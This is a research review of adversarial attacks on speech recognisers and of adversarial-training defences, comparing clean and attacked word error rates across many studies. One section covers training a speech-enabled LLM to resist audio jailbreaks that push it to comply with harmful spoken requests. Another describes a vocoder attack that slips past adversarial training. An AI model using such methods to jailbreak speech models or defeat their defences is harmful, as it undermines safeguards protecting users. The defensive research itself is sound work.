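Developers can also filter the audio before it reaches the recogniser, without changing the recogniser itself. Nafez and colleagues tried two filters with an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium. A speech denoiser raised clean WER from 9.6% to 10.9% in Polish and from 12.5% to 14.2% in Portuguese, less than half the increase from standard adversarial fine-tuning. But WER under transferred attack was still 64% in Polish and 63% in Portuguese. A diffusion model, which adds noise to the recording and then reconstructs the speech, reduced these figures only to 52% and 54%, and more than doubled clean WER, to 23.1% and 29.4%.

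### Perturbations from a fixed public model

TransferBreaker loses less clean accuracy mainly because it computes perturbations on the frozen public model. Nafez and colleagues tested this separately by computing every training perturbation on that model instead of the model in training. Averaged over three models and three languages, this added 2.3 points to clean WER, compared with 4.6 for standard adversarial fine-tuning on the same nine combinations. WER under attack from the public model was also lower, at 27% compared with 43%.

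The linear approximation explains the difference. Standard adversarial fine-tuning penalises the absolute gradients |*gᵢ*| of the model in training, as in the first sum below. Perturbations from the public model lead to the second sum, where *sᵢ* is +1 or −1, the sign of the public model's gradient at audio sample *i*:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

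The two are equal only if the gradients of both models have the same sign at every sample. This holds at the start of fine-tuning, when the models are identical, but not for long. If all gradients have the same size and 60% of the signs agree, the second sum is 20% of the first, because the 40% that disagree cancel 40 of the 60 percentage points that agree.

A network can also reduce the second penalty without becoming less sensitive. Suppose a recording has two samples, each with a gradient of 0.001 and a public-model sign of +1. Both sums equal 0.002. If training changes the second gradient to −0.001, the second sum falls to zero while the first stays at 0.002. The network still responds to its input as strongly as before, so it can use faint cues to tell words apart, but the public model's perturbation no longer raises its loss. Standard adversarial fine-tuning prevents this by recomputing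 the signs after every update, so the network can reduce the penalty only by responding more weakly.

In the same example, the developer gives up protection against an attacker who can compute the signs on the fine-tuned network. That attacker will find +1 and −1 and raise the loss by the full 0.002 × ε. Training on a fixed model's perturbations protects against attacks that follow that model's gradients, but much less against others.

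The measurements agree with this. The table gives the average WER for Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese. The last column gives the range over the four model-language combinations that exclude MMS-1B.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean | Attack from public model | Attack from surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 12.9% | 91% | – | – |
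| Model in training (standard) | 17.2% | 38% | 45% | 54.1–61.6% |
| Fixed public model | 15.2% | 23% | 57% | 61.9–69.8% |
| Both of these | 16.5% | 29% | 45% | – |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24% | 43% | 54.5–61.0% |

Training on perturbations from the fixed public model gives a WER two points lower than the standard defence on clean speech and 15 points lower under attack from that model. However, WER is 12 points higher under the surrogate attack and seven to nine points higher under white-box attack. The choice between the two defences depends on whether the developer expects attacks other than those made with the public model.

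TransferBreaker is a compromise that picks one of two kinds of perturbation at random for each batch. The first is computed from the fixed public model alone. The second uses a mixture of gradients from the public model and the model in training, whose share starts small and grows to half at the last step. A feature-matching loss also trains the encoder to bring its output for the perturbed audio closer to the public model's output for the original. Under white-box attack, TransferBreaker is within 0.6 points of the standard defence, and its clean WER is 0.5 to 2.5 points lower in the same four combinations.

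This is evidence that robustness does not require the full 3.9-point loss on clean speech. If a different choice of perturbations gives the same white-box WER with fewer clean errors, then part of the loss from standard adversarial fine-tuning comes from the training method. Better methods might also reduce the remaining 2.5 points, though these results don't show that they would reduce them to zero.

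### Adjusting the weight on perturbed speech

A developer can trade robustness for clean accuracy by changing how much the perturbed copy counts in training. Nafez and colleagues tried three weights for TransferBreaker on Polish speech. With Whisper-medium, which has a clean WER of 9.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, the results were:

- A weight of 2 gave a clean WER of 11.5% and a WER under transferred attack of 25.9%.
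- A weight of 4, the default, gave 12.0% and 24.2%.
- A weight of 6 gave 13.2% and 24.8%.

Clean WER rises with the weight, as expected. For wav2vec 2.0, it rose from 16.1% to 16.8% and then 17.4%. For Whisper, raising the weight from 4 to 6 added 1.2 points of clean WER and brought no improvement under attack. Nafez and colleagues suggest no reason, but the loss on perturbed speech may have reached the lowest level the model can reach with 30 hours of data.

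The default weight may be too high for a developer who cares about total errors. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 increases word error rate by 0.5 points on clean speech and lowers it by 1.7 points under attack, so it reduces total errors only if attackers have altered at least nearly a quarter of the recordings. For wav2vec 2.0, they would have to have altered nearly half. These differences are small enough that a repeated training run could change them, and the test covers only attacks from the public model. A higher weight might help more against a surrogate or white-box attack.

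The three weights also cover a narrow range. If the clean and perturbed losses are equal, perturbed speech makes up two thirds of the combined transcription loss at a weight of 2, 80% at 4 and 86% at 6. So the model trains mostly on perturbed speech at every setting, which may be why even the lowest weight leaves clean WER 1.9 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Testing a weight of 0.5 or 0.25 would show far better how much clean accuracy a developer has to give up for the first gains in protection.

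Another setting controls how much the mixed perturbations depend on the model being trained. Increasing that model's final share from 20% to 50% and then 100% raised clean WER for Polish Whisper-medium only from 11.9% to 12.0% and then 12.3%. WER under the surrogate attack was 48.5%, 44.1% and 45.2%, respectively. The 50% setting is clearly a good trade-off, since it lowers WER under attack by 4.4 points compared with 20% and raises clean WER by 0.1 points.

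Longer training helps less. When Nafez and colleagues doubled standard adversarial fine-tuning from four passes to eight, WER on clean Polish speech fell from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper-medium and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning reaches 9.6% and 12.2% in four passes, so stopping too early explains only a small part of the lost accuracy.

### English audiobooks

English recognisers start with far fewer errors, so the same relative increase adds far fewer errors. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested four variants of adversarial training on Whisper-small with LibriSpeech. Clean WER was 4.75% without adversarial training and between 5.70% and 5.86% with it. That is about one extra error per 100 words, or a relative increase of 20% to 23%. Nafez and colleagues found a similar relative increase of 24% for standard adversarial fine-tuning,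 despite the different language, model and starting accuracy.

The agreement may be partly coincidental, because the English comparison lacks a control. Liao and colleagues compared the undefended Whisper-small, as released by OpenAI, with defended versions that had also been trained on LibriSpeech recordings. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same recordings might have lowered the WER below 4.75%, in which case adversarial training raised it by more than one percentage point. Fine-tuning might instead have raised the WER slightly, as it sometimes does on a narrow dataset, in which case adversarial training accounts for less of the increase.

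In Liao and colleagues' tests on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin speech, the character error rate on clean recordings fell from 6.29% without a defence to between 5.22% and 5.87% with one. However, they had fine-tuned the undefended model on the dataset's development set and the defended models on its larger training set. The extra Mandarin speech could easily account for the improvement, so these results don't show that adversarial training improved transcription.

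The protection in English depended heavily on the attack. All of the attacks were transferred, with perturbations computed on the undefended Whisper-small:

- Plain PGD raised the undefended model's WER to 61%, but that of the defended models only to between 8% and 10%.
- PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, raised it to 78% without a defence and to 16% or 17% with one.
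- A further refinement, which also evens out differences between gradients at neighbouring points, reached 79% and between 30% and 39%.

Nafez and colleagues also use momentum in their test attack, so the second result is the fairest comparison with theirs. Reporting only plain PGD would make the defence look about twice as good as it does against an attack with momentum.

Liao and colleagues also designed an attack that adversarial training barely weakens. It alters the features that another speech encoder, WavLM, extracts from the recording, rather than adding a small disturbance to the waveform. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, then turns the altered features back into speech. The attack raised WER to 75% for the undefended model and to 67–71% for the defended ones. Human listeners transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%.

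The regenerated waveform can sound almost the same as the original yet differ from it by far more than the budget used in training. Adversarial training didn't cover such changes, so the attack doesn't contradict its guarantee. But the attack weakens the case for accepting an extra error per 100 words, since an attacker who uses a vocoder instead of PGD can still do most of the damage.

### Earlier measurements

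Older studies of clean WER give smaller or less relevant figures. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared defences for two recognisers trained on the full 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Clean WER rose from 10.9% to 13.2% for DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and from 4.4% to 5.6% for Espresso, a Transformer with a text decoder. These relative increases of 21% and 27% are about the same as in the adversarial training studies.

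But Żelasko and colleagues used noise augmentation, not adversarial training. They added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 to the training recordings. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the loudest noise has about 36 times the power of the speech (an SNR of about −16 dB). A recogniser trained on noise this loud will probably learn to ignore faint cues, whether or not the noise is optimised.

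Training with noise did make the models somewhat more robust. Under a seven-step PGD attack that could change each sample by up to 0.001, it lowered WER from 46.4% to 30.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and from 7.9% to 6.1% for Espresso. When the limit was 0.0001, however, noise training raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 15.2% to 22.4%. A rise in clean WER therefore doesn't show that a defence is working.

The first real before-and-after figures for adversarial fine-tuning in this line of work come from the same group at Johns Hopkins University. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) started from a recogniser already trained on LibriSpeech, because adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging. They also added a little random noise to every test recording. With this noise, clean WER was 4.66%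 before adversarial fine-tuning and 4.73% after.

An increase of 0.07 points is too small to mean much, since it amounts to one or two words out of roughly 2,000 in the 100 test recordings. In a second set of measurements, Joshi and colleagues report 4.78% and 4.97% for the same two systems. These figures probably differ from the first set because the random noise was different. The loss was at most a few tenths of a point, and 100 recordings are too few to measure it more precisely.

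Several differences could explain why the loss of clean accuracy was so much smaller than the 3.9 points in the multilingual experiments. Joshi and colleagues drew the cap for each training perturbation at random between 0.0001 and 0.02, on a logarithmic scale, so half of the caps were below about 0.0014. For speech at a level of 0.05, perturbations under those lower caps have an SNR of 31 dB or more, which makes them much fainter than the 22 dB perturbations that Nafez and colleagues used. Joshi and colleagues also started with a recogniser trained on 960 hours of English in the same style as the test recordings, and fine-tuned it with a tenth of the original learning rate. Each of these should have reduced the loss, but no experiment separates their effects.

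The protection was modest too. With a cap of 0.01, adversarial fine-tuning reduced WER from 66% to 40% under a seven-step white-box attack, and from 101% to 69% when the attack ran for 500 steps.

Joshi and colleagues got better protection by placing a denoiser in front of the recogniser and training with perturbations computed against both networks together. Updating only the denoiser cut WER under the 500-step attack to 25% but raised clean WER to about 5.7%. Updating both networks kept clean WER lower, at about 5.2%, but left WER under that attack at 62%. In this study, the defence with the most clean errors also best resisted a long attack. The differences in clean WER are small, but the trade-off is in the same direction as in the later work.

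### Encoders trained against jailbreaks

Unlike the experiments above, *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to resist jailbreaks. The model joins a speech encoder to FLAN-T5, a language model. The team computed perturbations that push the model towards agreeing to a harmful spoken request, then trained it to refuse the perturbed request. They alternated this with ordinary training on harmless questions. The data was four hours of harmful requests and 150 hours of harmless speech, all synthetic.

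With the larger of two language models, the share of safe answers under a strong white-box attack was 71% after adversarial training, compared with 49% after ordinary safety training. The share of relevant answers rose from 83% to 86%. Alexos and colleagues conclude that adversarial training caused no unnecessary loss of performance on audio without an attack, but their evidence is that the model refused unperturbed harmful requests at least as often as before. They don't report WER before and after the defence, which would have been easy to obtain because they had pretrained the system on LibriSpeech transcription.

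Huang and colleagues didn't measure WER either, but their tests on Qwen2-Audio show that too large a perturbation can harm ordinary use. When they made the perturbation of the model's activations ten times larger than their default, accuracy fell from 46% to 39% on spoken biology questions but rose from 36% to 39% on mathematics. These tests are a poor substitute for measuring WER, because a model can mishear a word or two and still answer a multiple-choice question correctly.

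Research on the encoders themselves doesn't fill this gap. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) covers wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, but it tests them on classification tasks, which have one answer per recording, rather than on transcription. It uses untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong answer.

Training against jailbreaks could well cause fewer transcription errors than training against transcription attacks. A refusal is a single decision about a whole request, and the model can often make it correctly without recognizing every consonant, so the training loss puts less pressure on the encoder to suppress its response to faint sounds. If the developer freezes the encoder and updates only the language model, the encoder's features don't change, so the WER of a separate transcriber that uses them stays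 the same. The language model's own transcripts could still get worse, for example if it learns to refuse when a recording merely sounds distorted.

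## Noisy speech, and when adversarial examples lower the error rate

Adversarial training can reduce a recogniser's errors on noisy speech even when it increases them on clean speech. Some teams have used adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy, and a few report fewer errors on clean speech too. The teams used very different perturbations, and hardly any attacked the finished recogniser, so these gains do not necessarily conflict with the 3.9 points of clean accuracy that Nafez and colleagues lost with standard adversarial fine-tuning.

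### Why a harmful example can be useful training data

A network learns little from many of the random alterations used in noise augmentation, because it already handles them correctly. Adversarial examples are designed to exploit its current weaknesses. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), an overview of wake-word detection systems, describes the effect of training on them as smoothing. A network with too little training data can change its output abruptly between similar sounds, and retraining it on FGSM examples makes those changes more gradual. According to the overview, such retraining sharply reduced both false alarms and missed keywords in one model.

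Adversarial examples also cover a wider range of disturbance sizes than random noise does. Random noise spread over an image's thousands of pixels almost always has the same total size, so a network trained only on noisy images can become tuned to that size. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports an example with small photographs, in which a network trained this way had its lowest loss close to the training noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training avoids this problem by penalising the worst change of any size up to the budget.

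A developer can also avoid it by leaving half of the images free of noise. In the same study, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for the best adversarially trained network. The test corruptions included the same kind of noise, which favours noise training. Even so, a fair test of adversarial examples needs a comparison with a well-tuned noise-trained model, which most speech studies lack.

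### Babble and telephone compression

Nafez and colleagues tested their ordinary and TransferBreaker models on Polish recordings with two everyday kinds of damage. One was babble, the sound of several people talking, at an SNR of 15 dB, meaning the babble had about 1/32 of the power of the speech. The other was AMR-NB, a mobile telephone codec that discards high frequencies and stores an approximation of the rest. The table gives the WER.

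| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean | Babble | Telephone codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Whisper-medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS-1B | Ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS-1B | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

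The robust models degrade less than the ordinary ones in all six comparisons. Babble adds 1.2 points to the WER of the robust Whisper and 3.3 to that of the ordinary one. The corresponding increases are 3.9 and 10.4 points for wav2vec 2.0, and 3.4 and 6.7 for MMS-1B.

Smaller degradation doesn't always mean fewer errors. The robust Whisper still has a slightly higher WER in babble than the ordinary one, because its WER on clean speech was already 2.4 points higher. A word that a model gets wrong on the clean recording can't become a new error when noise is added, so a less accurate model has fewer words left to get wrong. In the extreme case, a recogniser that never output anything would have a WER of 100% with or without noise, and so no degradation.

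The robust models average 2.9 more errors per 100 words on clean speech, 1.0 fewer in babble and 3.0 fewer through the codec. A service with a mixture of clean and telephone recordings would therefore have about the same number of errors overall if about half the recordings came through the codec. With a mixture of clean and babble recordings, about three quarters would have to contain babble. A call centre that receives only compressed speech could have fewer transcription errors with TransferBreaker even if nobody attacked it.

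A possible explanation for the larger benefit with the codec is that robust models rely less on faint cues. The codec removes high frequencies, where sounds such as *s* and *f* have much of their energy. No experiment has tested this explanation.

These results don't show that adversarial training is a good way to prepare for noise. Nafez and colleagues didn't compare TransferBreaker with a model fine-tuned on noisy or compressed speech, and they didn't run the test on standard adversarial fine-tuning. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), ordinary noise augmentation cut Whisper-medium's WER on Sundanese, a language of Indonesia, from 199% to 56% in very loud noise. That noise was far louder than the Polish babble, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable. But a developer concerned only with noise should probably try noise augmentation first, since it needs no gradient search.

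### One-step examples on speech features

An early experiment on adversarial examples as augmentation has the control that the Polish test lacks. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with several kinds of added noise and different microphones. Even the version trained without adversarial examples used a mixture of clean and noisy speech, with signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 20 dB.

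For each batch, they updated the weights on the original recordings, computed an FGSM perturbation and updated again on the perturbed versions. They perturbed the 40 filter-bank values that describe each short frame of sound, not the waveform. They moved every value up or down by 0.3, a size they chose on a separate development set.

They also tried teacher-student training, in which a network trained on clean speech provides target outputs for a second network that receives the noisy version. They used this method to compare adversarial shifts with random shifts of the same size.

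| Training | Clean | Noise | Microphone change | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Ordinary + adversarial | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student + adversarial | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |
| Teacher-student + random | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |

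Adversarial examples cut the average WER by 14%, but this average mostly reflects noisy speech. The two noisy sets have 1,980 recordings each and the other two have 330 each, so clean speech counts for only one fourteenth. Recordings with both noise and a microphone change account for about 92% of the improvement. WER fell by 0.24 points on recordings with noise alone and rose by 0.30 points on clean speech. If the clean sentences average 16 words, that rise is about 16 extra errors in 5,300 words, so chance could explain much of it.

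The direction of the perturbation matters. The random shifts lowered the average WER of the teacher-student model by 0.22 points, whereas the adversarial shifts lowered it by 1.20. On clean speech, the random shifts raised WER by 0.76 points and the adversarial shifts raised it by 0.22. Training on twice as many examples therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit, and in this case the loss of clean accuracy isn't specific to adversarial examples.

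Sun and colleagues found smaller gains on CHiME-4, a set of speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. With shifts of 0.1, WER fell from 30.6% to 28.8% on real recordings and from 26.6% to 25.2% on simulated ones. WER fell in all four environments, but the test had no clean speech, so it couldn't measure whether accuracy on clean speech dropped.

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, report lower error rates on both ordinary and noisy speech. They trained on recorded talks for ten passes over the data and, in the last five, added a perturbed copy of a batch with a probability of 5%. The perturbations were made to the features in one step, with a random size of up to 0.3. With the same decoding settings, the better of their two models had a WER of 16.5% on the ordinary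 test set, compared with 18.6% for the baseline. With white noise at 5 dB, its WER was 65.8%, compared with 68.3% for the baseline.

But the baseline was a published model with 50 million parameters, whereas the adversarially trained models had 14 million and a different design. The improvement is also nearly the same on ordinary speech (2.1 points), in faint noise (2.6) and in loud noise (2.5). A better architecture or training recipe would produce the same pattern. Without a 14-million-parameter model trained only on the original recordings, we can't tell how much the adversarial examples contributed.

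### Examples that stay close to real speech

Two methods presented at Interspeech 2023 were tested with better controls. Both are based on the idea that adversarial examples improve accuracy only if they resemble natural inputs. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) argued that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions, so a network should keep separate normalisation statistics for each.

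Kim, Shim and Chang (2023), in *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization*, replace the gradient search with a small network called a converter. Their method is known as GPAT. The converter receives the features of a clean recording and learns to change them by minimising

$$L_{\text{converter}} = -L_{\text{recogniser}} + \alpha D$$

where *D* is the average squared distance between the changed and original features, and α is 1,000. The first term rewards changes that cause errors, and the second keeps the changes small. The recogniser trains on both versions, and the developer discards the converter afterwards. There is no hard cap on the change, so GPAT doesn't promise robustness within any particular budget.

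When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of wav2vec 2.0 on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, GPAT lowered WER from 6.1% to 5.3% on the easier test set and from 13.3% to 12.4% on the harder one. The comparison model already used SpecAugment, which hides random blocks of the features during training. With 960 hours, GPAT lowered WER from 3.4% to 3.1% on the easier set and from 8.5% to 8.2% on the harder one. GPAT also lowered the WER of every other model they tried, including HuBERT and WavLM.

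They then removed each of the converter's two terms in turn:

- With only the adversarial term, WER rose to 6.4% on the easier set and 13.7% on the harder one.
- With only the closeness term, it fell to 5.8% and 12.9%.
- With both terms, it fell to 5.3% and 12.4%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adversarial examples help only when their distribution matches that of clean speech. But the closeness term is also the only limit on perturbation size, so removing it allows arbitrarily large perturbations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the examples help because they resemble clean speech or because the perturbations are small.

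When GPAT's converter was trained with only the closeness term, it soon returned its input unchanged, yet the recogniser still improved by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Each recording then contributed twice to every update, which may itself have helped. About 40% of GPAT's gain may therefore not come from adversarial examples.

In *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) perturb an internal representation of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Their method, WAPAT, computes a one-step perturbation that increases the recogniser's loss. To help guide the perturbation's direction, it uses copies of the recording with changes such as added noise, altered pitch or reverberation. They fine-tuned SpeechLM, a pretrained speech model, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on eight other datasets, ranging from business meetings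 to parliamentary speeches.

WER hardly changed on LibriSpeech, going from 3.34% to 3.32% on the easier test set and from 7.38% to 7.28% on the harder one. Average WER on the eight other datasets fell from 36.5% to 32.6%. It fell to 35.2% with phoneme perturbations but no augmented copies, and to 34.2% with the same augmentation but no adversarial examples. So ordinary augmentation alone achieved more than half of the improvement.

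Qi and colleagues also tried a version of Sun and colleagues' method, which they describe as acting on the waveform. They report an average WER of 36.2%, barely better than the 36.5% without adversarial training. But their figures for the eight datasets average 35.0%, both for this method and for SpecAugment. Either way, the method didn't beat SpecAugment's simple masking on a strong pretrained model, and it left WER on LibriSpeech essentially unchanged.

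### Why some studies find gains and others losses

The studies differ in several ways at once. The GPAT figure in the table is for wav2vec 2.0 with 100 hours of training data. The last column shows whether anyone attacked the finished model.

| Work | Training perturbation | Perturbed share of the loss | Change in clean WER | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nafez and colleagues, standard defence | Ten steps on the waveform at 22 dB | 80% | +3.9 points | 50 steps on the waveform |
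| Sun and colleagues | One step on filter-bank features | 50% | +0.3 | None |
| Kürzinger and colleagues | One step on filter-bank features | About 5%, in the second half of training | −2.1, against a different model | One step on features |
| Kim and colleagues | Learned converter on features | 50% | −0.8 | None |
| Qi and colleagues | One step on phoneme representations | 100% | −0.02 | None |

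The size of the perturbation is the best-supported explanation. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on images, a network trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255 of the pixel range classified 82.7% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 73.8% for the usual budget of 8/255 and 74.6% for an ordinary network. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found that smaller budgets gave better accuracy on corrupted images. In speech, Qi and colleagues tried three sizes, and the middle one gave the lowest average WER, 32.6%, compared with 34.4% for the smallest and 33.2% for the largest.

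However, a small budget doesn't guarantee better clean accuracy. Even with the best budget of this kind, the accuracy of Kireev and colleagues' network on clean images fell from 95.1% to 93.3%. For larger photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% to 47.7%.

Where the perturbation acts may matter as much as its size. If the filter-bank features are natural logarithms of energy, a shift of 0.3 changes the energy in each band by about 35%, or 1.3 dB. The proportion is the same for a loud vowel and a faint consonant, so the consonant survives, but a waveform perturbation at 22 dB can drown out the faintest sounds. This difference would explain why Sun and colleagues lost so little, but nobody has compared the two kinds of perturbation on the same recogniser.

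The share of clean speech in training explains less. Qi and colleagues updated their recogniser only on perturbed examples and lost no clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues found that mixing clean and perturbed images made little difference once they had tuned the budget. The share probably matters more when perturbations are large. Nafez and colleagues found in the multilingual experiments that clean WER rose as they increased the weight on perturbed speech.

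Any form of augmentation can be more useful when training data is scarce. GPAT reduced a Transformer recogniser's errors by 9.8% with 100 hours of speech and by 3.4% with 960 hours. But Nafez and colleagues lost clean accuracy with only about 30 hours per language, so scarce data alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to judge because none of these speech studies compares one-step with multi-step training at the same budget. Kireev and colleagues point out that one step works as well as several when the budget is small. With larger budgets, a network can learn to resist FGSM while remaining vulnerable to PGD.

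Most of the studies that report gains tested no attack. Kürzinger and colleagues did test one, and word error rate under attack fell from about 90% to between 57% and 59%. But they generated the attack with the same one-step method they used in training, and they perturbed the features directly, which a real attacker who controls only the sound can't do. Kim and colleagues show that their model's loss surface is flatter, which is not a measurement of robustness.

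A team that cares only about accuracy will choose the perturbation budget that gives the lowest WER, which may be far too small to stop an attacker. The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence that a developer can get strong protection without losing accuracy on clean speech. To find out, a team would have to train one recogniser at a range of budgets, along with a noise-trained control, and test each model on clean speech, on noisy speech and against a multi-step waveform attack.

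### Noise augmentation as protection against attacks

If adversarial examples can help with noise, training on noisy speech might also help against attacks. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) tested this on four recognisers trained or fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. Each recogniser had three versions, one with no augmentation, one with only speed changes, and one with speed changes, background noise and reverberation.

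They then ran a white-box attack with up to 3,000 steps on 300 recordings per model. The attack succeeded if the recogniser output exactly the sentence the attacker had chosen. The table compares no augmentation with the full set. The two models labelled "seq2seq" have an encoder and a text decoder and differ mainly in their vocabulary and language model.

| Model | Clean WER | Noisy WER | Attack success |
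|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.11% → 2.95% | 5.39% → 5.12% | 100% → 100% |
| Seq2seq 1 | 8.18% → 8.57% | 19.52% → 11.51% | 88.3% → 74.0% |
| Seq2seq 2 | 9.23% → 10.01% | 21.08% → 14.35% | 98.3% → 96.0% |
| Transformer | 9.90% → 8.51% | 19.91% → 18.85% | 100% → 100% |

Only the two seq2seq models became noticeably harder to attack, and they also improved most in noise. The attacker had to make the perturbation 3.3 dB louder for the first and 4.3 dB louder for the second, which means peaks about 46% and 65% higher. For wav2vec 2.0, the loudness didn't change. Both seq2seq models lost some accuracy on clean speech, 0.4 points for the first and 0.8 for the second.

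Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training, which is reasonable given the gains on noisy speech. But it is a weak defence, since the attack still succeeded on at least 74% of recordings. The attack may also do more harm than the success rate measures, because an attempt that fails to produce the attacker's chosen sentence can still ruin the transcript.

The results for speed changes alone suggest that some of these differences are due to chance. When wav2vec 2.0 was trained with only speed changes, the attack needed an average of 343 steps to first succeed, compared with 155 without augmentation, and the perturbation had to be 5.8 dB louder. When the training also included noise and reverberation, both figures were almost identical to those without augmentation.

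## Speaker, emotion and sound-event recognition

Researchers have to use separate classifiers to test whether adversarial training removes information about the speaker, emotion or background sounds from an encoder's features, because word error rate (WER) doesn't measure this. Most results come from small single-task networks, and all concern defences against misclassification, not jailbreaks.

### Cues that robust training might remove

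Listeners recognise a voice mainly by its pitch and by the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Breathiness and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds also help. *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) lists pitch, tempo, intensity and spectral features as cues to emotion. Non-speech sounds differ in their spectrum and in how they begin, repeat and fade. For example, a bark is short and abrupt, whereas an engine hums steadily.

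Some cues to speaker, emotion and sound events are loud, such as shouting or the speaker's pitch, which is present in every vowel. Others are faint, such as the breath noise in a tired voice or an engine behind a conversation. Since adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes in the waveform, it might remove the faint cues even if the network still transcribes words correctly. This lost-cue hypothesis predicts that speaker and emotion recognition will lose more accuracy than word recognition, and that the loss will grow with the perturbation budget.

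Speaker identity and background noise last for a whole recording, so a classifier can add up a faint cue over many audio samples. An attacker's perturbation adds up just as fast, so a longer recording doesn't protect the cue. If a cue has an average size of 0.001 and the attacker can change each sample by 0.002, the attacker can reverse the cue as easily in a five-second recording as in a one-second one.

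The attacker's perturbation budget limits how faint a background sound any classifier can reliably detect. As with "fin" and "in", an attacker can make a recording with a quiet engine identical to one without it by changing each by half the engine's amplitude, a change 6 dB fainter than the engine. So if the budget limits the perturbation's total energy to 22 dB below the speech, no classifier under attack can reliably detect a sound more than 16 dB below the speech. With a 30 dB budget, the limit is 24 dB.

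### Words, speakers and emotions on the same encoder

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* tests the hypothesis most directly. It adapts large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM to four tasks. Two of them, spotting keywords and recognising the intent of a spoken command, depend on the words. The other two depend largely on the voice: identifying speakers in VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, and choosing among four emotions in IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations.

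In ordinary adaptation, the encoder stays frozen and the developer trains only a linear classifier on a weighted mixture of its layers. Full adversarial fine-tuning also updates the encoder, separately for each task. The researchers' method first trains the encoder on unlabelled speech to keep the features of every layer stable, then applies ordinary adaptation. All perturbations have an SNR of at least 30 dB. The table gives the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0, the only encoder on which they tried full adversarial fine-tuning.

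| Task | Ordinary, clean | Stable features, clean | Full adversarial, clean | Full adversarial, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2% | 93.7% | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| Intent | 94.1% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Speaker | 87.6% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 53.0% |
| Emotion | 67.5% | 65.2% | 62.6% | 38.7% |

Full adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points for speaker recognition and 4.9 for emotion recognition, compared with 4.2 for keywords and 3.3 for intent. This is the order the hypothesis predicts. But the standard deviation of accuracy across the three runs was 1.1 to 1.7 points, so the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

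The pattern is clearer for the stable-features method, which lost an average of 3.1 points on speaker recognition, 2.2 on emotion recognition and 1.4 on the two word tasks, with the same order on each of the three encoders. But a simpler method that stabilises only the last layer lost almost as much on the word tasks (3.3 points) as on speaker recognition (3.5), and less on emotion recognition (2.6).

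The comparison also depends on the measure used. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the number of errors rose by 88% for keywords, 56% for intent, 44% for speakers and 15% for emotions, the opposite of the predicted order. Neither measure is clearly right. A keyword classifier that is 95% accurate probably has more evidence than it needs, so it can lose some cues without making a mistake. Emotion classifiers already make so many errors that even a serious loss of information adds only a small percentage.

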